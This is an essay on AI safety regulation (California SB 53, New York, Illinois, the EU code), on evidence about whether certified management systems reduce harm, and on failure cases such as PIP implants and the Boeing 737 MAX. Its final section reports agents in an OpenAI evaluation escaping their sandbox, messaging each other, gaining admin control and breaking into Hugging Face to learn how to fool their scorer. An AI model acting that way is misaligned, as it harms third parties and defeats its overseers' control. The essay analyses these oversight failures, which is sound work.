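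The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's penalty clause, which applies to a large developer that fails to publish a required document, misleads the public, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The Illinois General Assembly added failing to have an audit to the list and, like New York, capped penalties for later violations at $3 million.

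These are small sums for the companies involved. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. If a company cared only about California's penalty and expected to pay the maximum once, it would break any promise that cost more than $1 million to keep. The laws don't define how to count violations, so a court might count each model, each day or each broken commitment separately, which could make the total much larger.

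A developer publicly found to have broken its own safety plan could lose customers, employees and government contracts, and the finding could help the other side in a later lawsuit. The California, New York and Illinois laws all leave duties under other laws intact. Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations of their Acts. California's law has no such express bar, but only the attorney general can seek its civil penalty.

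In Europe, developers are penalized for breaking the AI Act, not the code. A signatory that breaks its framework hasn't automatically broken the law, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complied. The Commission can then ask for information, get access to the model or order a recall. These powers start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

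### When the developer decides what its plan means

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. As a precaution, it treated the model as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, a level defined in its own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a US watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving, that OpenAI hadn't put them in place, and that it had therefore broken the new law.

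OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model had both strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed this model lacked that ability. It also accepted that the wording was ambiguous.

The allegation doesn't prove a violation, but OpenAI's reply shows a weakness in this kind of law. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it, and judged whether its model met the condition. SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it doesn't cover a failure to follow the framework, so a sincere misreading wouldn't be a complete defence. A court would still have to decide what the framework required.

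Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. If they treated frameworks the same way, developers would have a reason to write clearly. If they accepted any reasonable reading the developer offered, a vague framework would be safer for the developer than a precise one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can't use such a suit to have a court settle the question.

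### When the developer rewrites the plan

A developer can also openly change a plan it finds inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of the earliest safety frameworks, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Semafor and Transformer reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

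Anthropic has a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals determine how AI develops, and the world may be no safer. A company that knows it wouldn't keep a promise should also withdraw it before anyone relies on it. But a pledge to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because that is when a company is most tempted to neglect safety, and a pledge that applies only to a company with a comfortable lead will rarely require it to give up much.

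SB 53 lets a developer materially modify its safety framework without anyone's consent, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can't reject the justification for being weak. The EU code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and the updated framework must still be at least state-of-the-art. The AI Office could therefore challenge a change that made a framework inadequate.

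SB 53 also doesn't clearly settle whether a developer can rely on a change to its framework during the 30 days it has to publish that change. Suppose the company that promised two outside teams changes its framework to one team on Monday, releases the model on Tuesday and publishes the change four weeks later. The company will argue that it followed the framework in force on Tuesday. The attorney general can answer that the public framework still promised two teams, so the company misled people about its compliance. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to publish a change before they rely on it.

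A stricter fix would be to ban changes that weaken a framework. ARI applies that idea to the government's own rules in proposing that federal standards should never lower the level of protection. A ban would work less well for companies' voluntary promises. Some of these will turn out to be mistakes, such as a promise to run a test that a better one has replaced, and companies will make fewer promises if they can never withdraw them.

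Even without such a ban, these laws discourage ambitious promises. A company that promises two outside teams takes a legal risk that a rival promising one doesn't. Public pressure and New York's demand for detail push the other way, but neither is as reliable as a minimum standard for every developer, because a developer can't gain an advantage over its rivals by promising less than the minimum.

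Transparency laws do make it harder for a company to drop a safety commitment unnoticed. Anthropic could have quietly stopped following its pledge, but a company with a public, binding framework has to rewrite it where journalists, customers and legislators can see. A legislature can then decide that the remaining promises aren't enough.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

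The accord covers Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, and it asks for outside auditors a year after California decided not to require them. A company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment. But if a company copied its commitments under the accord into its safety framework, California could fine it for breaking them, so a cautious company might leave them out.

### Regulating the company or the model

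The state laws impose most of their duties on companies, but a company becomes subject to them by training a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would instead cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research.

Several arguments support this:

- **Some duties are the same for every model.** A company protects its model weights, supervises its staff and handles complaints in the same way for all its models, so a separate set of documents for each would mostly repeat itself.
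- **Harm can come before release.** A duty that begins when a company releases a model misses what happens in the laboratory, as in the July 2026 Hugging Face breach.
- **Models are hard to count.** A developer may update a model every few weeks, and lawyers can argue about which version is new. Companies are much easier to identify.
- **Capability doesn't track computing power.** The developer of a small but capable model such as o1-mini would still be spending heavily on research.

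One argument against applying these laws only to developers that spend above a threshold is that the harm comes from what models do. A small company might build a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by training it on a larger model's outputs, and the threshold would miss it while covering a rich company doing harmless research. A developer could also avoid the threshold by moving its riskiest work into a separate firm, unless the law counts affiliates together, as the state laws do when they measure revenue.

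Ball and Ramakrishnan's choice of spending over revenue matters because a start-up with $5 billion from investors and no revenue could train a model above 10^26 operations and still not need a safety framework in any of the three states. California's legislature recognised part of this problem in SB 53. It wrote that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year.

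Even when duties fall on the company, each model still needs to be examined, because a well-managed company can make a dangerous one. The state laws address this by requiring a report on every new frontier model that summarizes the risk assessments and their results. It seems right for the company to answer for its security, staffing and internal use all year round, and for the evidence on each model whenever it releases one.

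Research spending would be a better test of which developers must write a safety plan than the current combination of computing power and revenue, because it would cover a start-up that spends heavily on research but falls outside the current rule. Legislators could also keep a computing threshold, so that a company that trained an unusually large model on a small research budget would still have to write a plan.

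## Whether required and certified management reduces harm

Legislators who require safety plans and customers who ask suppliers for certificates both assume that better-managed firms do less harm. Researchers have tested this assumption for toxic chemicals, food poisoning and injuries at work. Most of the careful estimates of the reduction in harm fall between 10 and 30 per cent, but several of them rely on what the firms themselves reported.

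### Selection and effect

If certified firms have fewer accidents, certification may have made them safer (an effect), or safer firms may be more likely to apply for it (selection). A buyer can use the certificate to choose a safe supplier in either case, but a legislator deciding whether to require it needs to know which explanation is right, because forcing a careless firm to get certified won't give it the habits of the firms that volunteered.

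Suppose that over five years the injury rate at certified factories falls from 48 to 32 per 1,000 workers, while the rate at similar uncertified factories falls from 60 to 50. The certified factories' rate is 36 per cent lower at the end, but it was already 20 per cent lower at the start. The uncertified factories' rate fell by a sixth, and the same improvement would have taken the certified factories from 48 to 40. Their rate fell to 32, so the estimated effect of certification is a 20 per cent reduction.

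This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any permanent difference between the groups. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without certification. That assumption would be wrong if, for example, the certified factories had each just hired a new safety manager who would have reduced injuries anyway. Researchers limit the problem by matching each certified firm with uncertified firms that looked similar beforehand.

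### Planning laws for toxic chemicals

In the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required plants to plan how they would control toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without these laws. Plants under the planning laws reduced the total weight of their toxic releases by more than the others did, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. Selection bias is less of a concern here because plants didn't choose to be covered, but states that passed these laws may also have been stricter about pollution in other ways.

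The data are a bigger problem because plants report their own releases to a federal register, the Toxics Release Inventory, and only for chemicals they use in more than a threshold amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds, a plant that cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 would reduce its releases only from 4,000 pounds to about 3,800, but the register would no longer show any release.

Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, reported on the research project that produced Bennear's paper. They estimated that up to 40 per cent of the recorded decline in Massachusetts could come from plants dropping below the thresholds. Plants in other states also drop below thresholds, so it would be wrong to take 40 per cent off Bennear's result. Her estimate is too high only to the extent that planning laws made such drops more common.

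In a working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, Bui (2011) studied a wider group of state programmes, ranging from free technical advice to fines for not reporting. She followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003. After a state adopted a programme, its plants released 39 per cent less on average, but the programmes explained a fall of only about 12 per cent once she allowed for other influences.

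Bui found that advice and training for plants worked best. Fines for failing to report mostly had no effect, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. This fits Coglianese and Lazer's argument that a firm can hide what it finds if the regulator can't check. Reported releases rose under programmes that charged filing fees, possibly because plants were reporting more carefully rather than polluting more.

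A plan also has to lead to effective projects. Ranson, Cox and colleagues, in *The Impact of Pollution Prevention on Toxic Environmental Releases*, examined about 334,000 pollution prevention projects at 21,550 US facilities. The average project reduced releases of the chemical it targeted by 9 to 16 per cent in its first year. Changing the raw materials had a large effect, but better inventory control, such as using up old stock before it expired, had no detectable effect. A regulator who only counted projects would give equal credit to a plant that replaced a toxic solvent and a plant that improved its inventory control.

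These figures may overstate the benefit if a plant replaced one listed chemical with another. Ranson and colleagues compared the targeted chemical with other chemicals at the same plant, so a rise in the substitute would make the fall in the targeted chemical look larger. Their other comparison, with the same chemical at other plants, avoids this problem but still doesn't count the rise in the substitute.

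### Food safety plans

After an outbreak linked to apple juice in October 1996, the FDA required juice processors to adopt HACCP, the hazard planning method that meat plants use. In *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, Minor and Parrett (2017) applied difference-in-differences to national data on food poisoning from 1998 to 2008 and estimated that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year.

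The FDA had expected the rule to cost $23 million a year after the first year, according to the Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety*, which is critical of the rule. That would be roughly $45,000 to $50,000 per illness avoided. Minor and Parrett concluded that the benefits compared favourably with the costs.

It is less clear that planning caused the improvement. The Mercatus Center argues that "the solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization". According to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, the FDA's advisers recommended HACCP together with a "5-log reduction" standard, which requires processing to cut the number of dangerous bacteria 100,000-fold. The final rule included both. Most of the gain may therefore have come from heating the juice, which a performance rule alone would have achieved. A plan makes it more likely that someone notices when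 the heater fails, but the study can't separate that effect from the effect of heating.

The effect of the meat rule is also hard to isolate, because every plant had to comply, leaving no comparison group. The share of contaminated chicken carcasses fell by 56 per cent between 1995 and 2000. Williams and Ebel (2012) used a model to estimate that this prevented about 190,000 salmonella illnesses a year, with a range from 37,000 to 500,000. The rule also set a performance standard for *Salmonella*, which may have caused much of the fall.

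The Mercatus Center points out that the Department of Agriculture had admitted in advance that it was "without the knowledge to predict the effectiveness" of the rule. The department's early in-depth reviews found that the plans were often poor. Either mediocre plans were enough to improve hygiene considerably, or something else improved it.

### Certified safety at work

The best evidence on voluntary certification comes from OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that was the basis for its successor, ISO 45001. Like ISO 9001, it does not require a particular level of performance.

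Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, combined certification records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces between 1995 and 2016. They found that workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, they estimated that certification reduced the number of cases by a further 20 per cent, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or do restricted work by 24 per cent.

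The second figure helps to answer the objection that certified firms improved mainly by keeping injuries from counting as lost time. A firm can do this by bringing an injured worker back the next day to answer phones. If that explained most of the improvement, restricted work would have become more common. Matching can't rule out every other explanation, though, since a firm may seek certification just when its managers have begun to care more about safety.

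Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They used a Spanish government survey in which interviewers asked managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified, about accidents in the previous two years. The table gives accidents per 1,000 employees.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| All firms: minor accidents | 54.3 | 62.4 |
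| All firms: serious accidents | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| All firms: deaths | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Building firms: minor accidents | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Building firms: serious accidents | 0.64 | 5.33 |

Certification on its own explained 0.1 per cent or less of the variation in accident rates. Certificates were also more common in dangerous industries. Across 51 industries, the share of certified firms correlated at about 0.6 with the rates of both minor and serious accidents. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in risky industries are under pressure to look responsible, and that many adopt the standard mostly as a symbol.

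This doesn't contradict the American finding that safer workplaces tend to certify. Building firms may be more likely than offices to seek certificates, and safer building firms more likely than dangerous ones. If so, comparing all certified firms with all uncertified firms hides part of the benefit. In the Spanish data, the estimated benefit for minor accidents grew when the researchers accounted for industry, which supports this explanation. It shrank again when they accounted for size, because certified firms were larger and larger firms had fewer minor accidents per employee.

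Deaths were so rare that a few could have produced the alarming figure for them. The researchers seem to have averaged the rates of individual firms, and one death gives a tiny firm a very high rate. The gap was widest among mining and some manufacturing firms, about 170 of which were certified. A single death at a certified firm with three employees would account for almost all of the average for those 170.

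There are other reasons for caution about the Spanish study. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues observed firms only once, so, as they acknowledge, they can't show whether the firms became safer after certification. More than a third of the sample was certified, which is surprisingly high for a survey in which over a quarter of the firms had fewer than ten employees. They checked answers against outside records where they could, but some managers may have misunderstood the question.

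Macpherson and colleagues studied the Certificate of Recognition, a safety management programme in Ontario. They matched 346 certified firms with 310 uncertified ones and used insurance claims from 2009 to 2020, so the results don't depend on interviews with managers. Injuries that kept someone off work fell by 28 per cent more in the certified firms (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 37 per cent). Injuries that didn't keep anyone off work fell no faster in the certified firms than in the uncertified ones.

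The effect varied a lot around that average. The programme had an effect only in construction, and it worked best in larger firms and in firms that had certified recently. Macpherson and colleagues warn that unmeasured differences between the firms may explain part of the result in construction. The weaker results for firms that certified earlier could mean that the programme improved, or that the first firms to join had less room to improve.

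### Responsible Care and environmental certificates

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care at about the time Congress was writing its own rules on chemical accidents. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) reports that members had to assess their accident risks, write emergency plans, train employees and talk to people living nearby, but did not have to meet a required level of safety.

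In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used records of toxic releases to study the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. They found that members improved more slowly than chemical firms that hadn't joined. They attributed this to the lack of explicit sanctions, which let firms benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Members may also have differed from non-members in ways the study didn't capture. The result applies to an earlier, weaker version of the programme, because the industry association began requiring outside certification of members' management systems in 2003.

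Studies of environmental management systems in other industries have had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash cite a British study in which sites with such systems kept better records and trained more staff, but were no better than similar sites at avoiding accidents or enforcement action. Car assembly plants with these systems polluted as much as those without. Other studies found that certified US facilities reduced harmful air emissions more than uncertified ones. Coglianese and Nash thought the weight of the evidence was increasingly positive, although some of the favourable studies relied on managers' accounts of their own plants.

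They also give an example of how a success story can mislead. A Louisiana Pacific wood products plant found a way to recycle wood chips after it adopted an environmental management system. But the company adopted the system after the EPA sued it over illegal air pollution, and the lawsuit might have produced the same improvement without the system.

*Compliance Management Systems* (2021), a later review of systems meant to keep firms within the law, found fewer violations at firms with certain types of system. It called the effects "rather modest" and concluded that large organisations also need the right managers, culture and information technology.

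### Why the results differ

Researchers disagree partly because they counted different outcomes. The British sites improved their paperwork but not their accident record. In Ontario, certification reduced injuries that kept people off work but not other injuries. A researcher who counted only paperwork in Britain, or only minor injuries in Ontario, would have reached the wrong conclusion about serious injuries.

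Accident figures also depend on how they are collected. A good management system makes staff report more accidents, so a certified firm's recorded accidents can rise even as it becomes safer. Rewarding managers for low figures can reduce recorded accidents without making the firm safer. Insurance claims are more reliable than interviews because someone has to pay them, but firms can still discourage workers from claiming.

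Enforcement probably explains part of the difference too. The state planning laws were mandatory for the plants they covered, whereas Responsible Care had no explicit sanctions when King and Lenox studied it. Coglianese and Nash's collection of studies also gave a less favourable picture of voluntary programmes that lacked strong incentives. Strict audits ought to help for the same reason, and Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues criticise outside audits as often ambiguous and unreliable. But none of these studies compared strict auditors with lenient ones, so it is plausible but untested that better audits would produce larger effects.

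Finally, some hazards are easier to manage than others. Falls from roofs are a well-known hazard in construction, and an auditor can see whether there is a guard rail. This is one possible reason the Ontario programme worked in construction and not elsewhere.

### Whether AI developers keep their promises

Studies of AI developers so far measure what companies publish and promise. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises that leading developers began making in 2023. Their rubric gave credit for behaviour that the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

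A company that keeps its security arrangements secret gets no credit under this method, even if they are excellent. The zeros therefore show that outsiders couldn't confirm the companies had kept the promise, but don't prove that the companies broke it. This is still a serious failing for a public commitment, because people can't rely on it without a way to check it.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would still have reached only 52 per cent. The gap is too large for a few unsuitable criteria to explain, though a developer could argue that some of them don't suit AI.

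A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other, because vague promises are easy to keep. Both studies predate January 2026, when California made developers' own frameworks enforceable.

No published study links a quality management system, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a safety framework to fewer AI incidents. The certificates are too new for much evidence to have accumulated. OpenAI came first in Wang's ranking and its agents broke into Hugging Face a year later, so a high score doesn't rule out incidents. But one incident isn't enough to tell whether high scorers have fewer of them on average.

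### What carries over to AI

The workplace studies were possible because injuries are common. Suppose certification prevents 20 per cent of injuries, and researchers compare two equally large groups of workers. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, they need about 350 injuries in the uncertified group and 280 in the certified one. At the Spanish rate of 59 minor accidents per 1,000 employees over two years, 6,000 workers in each group would be enough. In practice the researchers would need more, because accident rates vary widely between firms.

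The same calculation for catastrophes would need hundreds of them, and none that meets California's definition is known to have happened. There are also too few frontier developers to compare. Most of the leading ones already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the state laws cover the same few companies, which leaves almost none for a comparison group.

Researchers could count smaller failures instead, such as missed safety tests, escapes from test environments or successful attempts to get dangerous answers out of a model. This would be much better than no data. But certification in Ontario had different effects on different kinds of injury, so a drop in small failures may not mean a drop in serious harm. A quality system might greatly reduce the number of forgotten tests without making a developer any more likely to notice that its model can help someone build a weapon.

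The incentives also differ. An employer pays for injuries through insurance premiums and lost work, so a safety system can save it money. A frontier developer would bear only part of the losses from a catastrophe, so it has less reason to make its safety system work. This makes the Responsible Care result more relevant to AI than the result from certified American workplaces. The pollution laws are also a closer comparison, because the plants' neighbours bore most of the harm. Those laws had a real benefit, but penalties worked best where regulators could verify the reports.

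Even if the 20 per cent figure carried over, it would justify the cost of a management system but would not make the risk acceptable. If a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, cutting that chance by a fifth is worth $200 million a year to society but still leaves a 0.8 per cent annual chance of the disaster.

Narrow AI systems are much easier to study, and the EU's high-risk rules will eventually cover many of them. Researchers could compare hospital triage models from certified companies with models from similar uncertified ones, before and after certification. They should count the patients whom each model wrongly ranked as non-urgent, using the hospitals' own records of deaths and intensive care admissions. The companies' incident reports would be a poor substitute, because the companies with the best monitoring would probably report the most incidents.

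From 2028, the Illinois audits of frontier developers will let outsiders see how often developers depart from their plans and whether those that do so more often also report more critical safety incidents, provided the companies don't redact too much. With so few companies, a convincing pattern would take many years to emerge.

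## When an approved process ends in harm

If certification prevents a fifth of injuries, the other four-fifths still happen, many of them at firms whose paperwork is in order. To choose the right response to one of those injuries, investigators need to know how that particular process allowed it, which they can't learn from averages.

Suppose again that a man with a tearing aorta dies in the waiting room after the triage model ranked him as non-urgent. The company's records are complete and the regulator had raised no objection. There are four main explanations:

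- **The procedure was only on paper.** The plan required staff to review every case in which a nurse overruled the model. Staff ticked the box each month without opening the log. A better plan won't help, because nobody followed the old one.
- **Staff followed the procedure, but it aimed at the wrong requirement.** The company carefully limited how often nurses overruled the model. Nobody counted the urgent patients whom both the model and the nurses missed.
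- **The procedure was sound, and a rare failure happened anyway.** The regulator had knowingly accepted that the model would miss one such patient in 10,000, and this was the one.
- **The product or its use changed afterwards.** The hospital started using the ranking to decide whom to send home, which nobody had tested.

A company has an obvious reason to prefer the rare-failure explanation, but the timing of the failure is a good check on it. Suppose engineers were 90 per cent sure that a product fails once in a million uses, and allowed a 10 per cent chance that they had made a mistake and it fails once in 1,000. The product then fails within its first 1,000 uses. The chance of that is about 63 per cent if they made the mistake and 0.1 per cent if they didn't, so the probability that they made it is now

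(0.10 × 0.632) / (0.10 × 0.632 + 0.90 × 0.001) ≈ 0.986

An early failure is therefore much better evidence that the safety analysis was wrong than that the company was unlucky.

### Why firms have procedures they don't follow

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for the gap between a firm's written procedures and what it does. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained why this gap is common even among honest organisations. Customers, governments and banks expect certain procedures, so a firm that adopts them gains trust and contracts whether or not they help with the work. But standard procedures often fit a particular firm badly, and following them exactly would slow it down. The easiest solution is to keep the procedures, let staff work as they think best, and avoid checking too closely whether the work follows the procedures.

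Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors had moved from checking a firm's work to checking the firm's own system of checks. He described two ways this can fail. In decoupling, a compliance department satisfies the auditors while everyone else ignores the audit. In colonisation, staff take the audit so seriously that they change their work to suit it. For example, the triage company's plan sends the hospital back to ranking patients by hand if nurses overrule the model more than twice in 100 cases. Nurses who dread ranking by hand may overrule the model less often, which would make the log look better even though care had got worse.

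An auditor who reads only the firm's own records will struggle to detect either problem. Decoupling at least leaves evidence outside those records, as the breast implant scandal showed.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. From September 2003, EU law put breast implants in the highest risk class for devices. PIP used the full quality assurance route, so its notified body, the German certification company TÜV Rheinland, didn't have to test the implants.

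In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013. He had admitted to the police that he had his staff hide the unapproved silicone from TÜV's auditors. PIP's procedures addressed the hazard and named the right material, but the company deliberately broke them.

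Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had PIP implants fitted in 2008 and removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the EU's highest court what the law required of a notified body.

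The answer came in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), which has three main parts:

1. A notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the maker's business records.
2. It does have a duty to be alert. If there is evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to establish whether the certificate can stand.
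3. Its involvement is meant to protect patients, but national law decides whether patients can claim compensation from it.

The law at the time allowed unannounced visits without requiring them, so the Court had little room to go further. But a duty that begins only when there is evidence puts careful auditors at a disadvantage, because an auditor who announces visits and doesn't check invoices is less likely to find evidence and so less likely to come under the duty.

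Leaving liability to national law also led to different results for women with the same implants. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, while the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* discusses what the ruling that left liability to national law means for private certification in EU law more widely. That ruling probably carries over to AI, because the AI Act also requires notified bodies to have liability insurance and contains no rule on whether injured people can sue them.

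The rules on inspections had begun to change before the ruling. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) advised notified bodies to compare the quantity of approved raw material with the quantity of finished products. For example, a company that makes 100,000 implants a year, each containing 300 grams of silicone, needs 30 tonnes. If its invoices show only eight tonnes of the approved kind, the auditor knows that something is wrong without understanding any chemistry. The Commission also recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years, lasting at least a day, in which two or more auditors would check a recently made device.

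The recommendation created no new duties. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits compulsory, but only once every five years, according to the Johner Institute, a consultancy. The auditors must also test samples. In December 2025 the Commission proposed easing the device rules to cut costs. The law firm Simmons & Simmons writes in *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* that the proposal would limit unannounced audits, and Osborne Clarke, another law firm, adds that the Commission could set the audit method itself. The notified bodies' association warned that easing some of the surveillance might endanger patients, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*. Notified bodies earn money from audits, so they aren't neutral, but the PIP case is good evidence for their view.

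AI auditors could make a comparison like the one with the silicone. If a developer's framework promises two weeks of dangerous-capability tests before each release, the developer's bills should include the computing time for those tests. The AI Act's Annex VII requires notified bodies to audit providers periodically, but it doesn't mention unannounced visits.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading activated flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to counter it.

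The rating that sets a program's level under DO-178C also determines how closely engineers analyse the rest of the system. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic. Indonesian investigators explained in their 2019 report that this rating meant Boeing didn't have to do the more rigorous analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic failures, in which engineers trace how each fault could spread. A higher rating would also have made it much harder to justify having MCAS rely on one sensor at a time, since US rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

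The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, but hadn't simulated the faulty sensor, which would also have set off several other warnings. The airline pilots therefore had to handle many problems at once, which the test pilots had not. A congressional committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and had called the result catastrophic.

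During development, Boeing also raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and kept the major rating. Some of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft didn't know about the increase.

The main failure was that the process was built around the wrong requirement. The software did what its specification called for, so tracing and testing more of the code would have confirmed that it met the specification. But parts of the process also failed. An international panel of aviation authorities found that Boeing and the FAA hadn't adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the safety analysis. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements.

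Keeping a product in use while its maker repairs the process can be dangerous, as the FAA's response to the first crash shows. In December 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash happened three months after that estimate.

The corrected MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event and can't overpower the pilots. A 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. It also stops the FAA from delegating certain decisions on new critical features to the manufacturer's employees until the agency has checked the assumptions about how people will react.

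Frontier developers' safety frameworks have the same weak point. The developer first decides which capability level its model has reached, which determines the safeguards it needs. If the rating is too low, the developer can carry out every later step correctly and still omit a safeguard the model needed. An auditor who checks whether the developer followed its framework would find nothing wrong. A regulator with time to examine only one part of the process should probably examine the rating, and should ask what evidence would have led the developer to choose a higher one.

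### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security flaws. Both ran as agents, systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. No authority had approved this arrangement, because the state laws on frontier developers require them to publish a plan but not to get it approved.

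The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of one group of its servers, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. They reported in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

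The environment was mostly working as designed, and the design did not allow for agents that cooperate through a shared internal service. On those facts, the procedure was silent about the hazard. That is a fair description of the situation in early May but not in July, because OpenAI had several warnings:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents for the first time |
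| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission. Around this time, an internal team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advise that stopping it isn't required |
| 5 July | After a breakdown, staff find that agents have taken administrator-level control of the shared service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking evaluations with new restrictions |
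| 8 July | Agents find another way to communicate and reach the internet |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the break-in to its own agents and begins to contain them |

Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, but says that the behaviour didn't fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and that the leaders responsible for responding didn't see the significance of the agents' messages. This explanation is plausible for the messages but less convincing for the events of 5 July, because unauthorised administrator access is clearly a security incident.

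OpenAI's most useful change is that it now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI is also separating its test environments from the internet with several independent controls, monitoring the models' written reasoning, and specifying who can stop a run.

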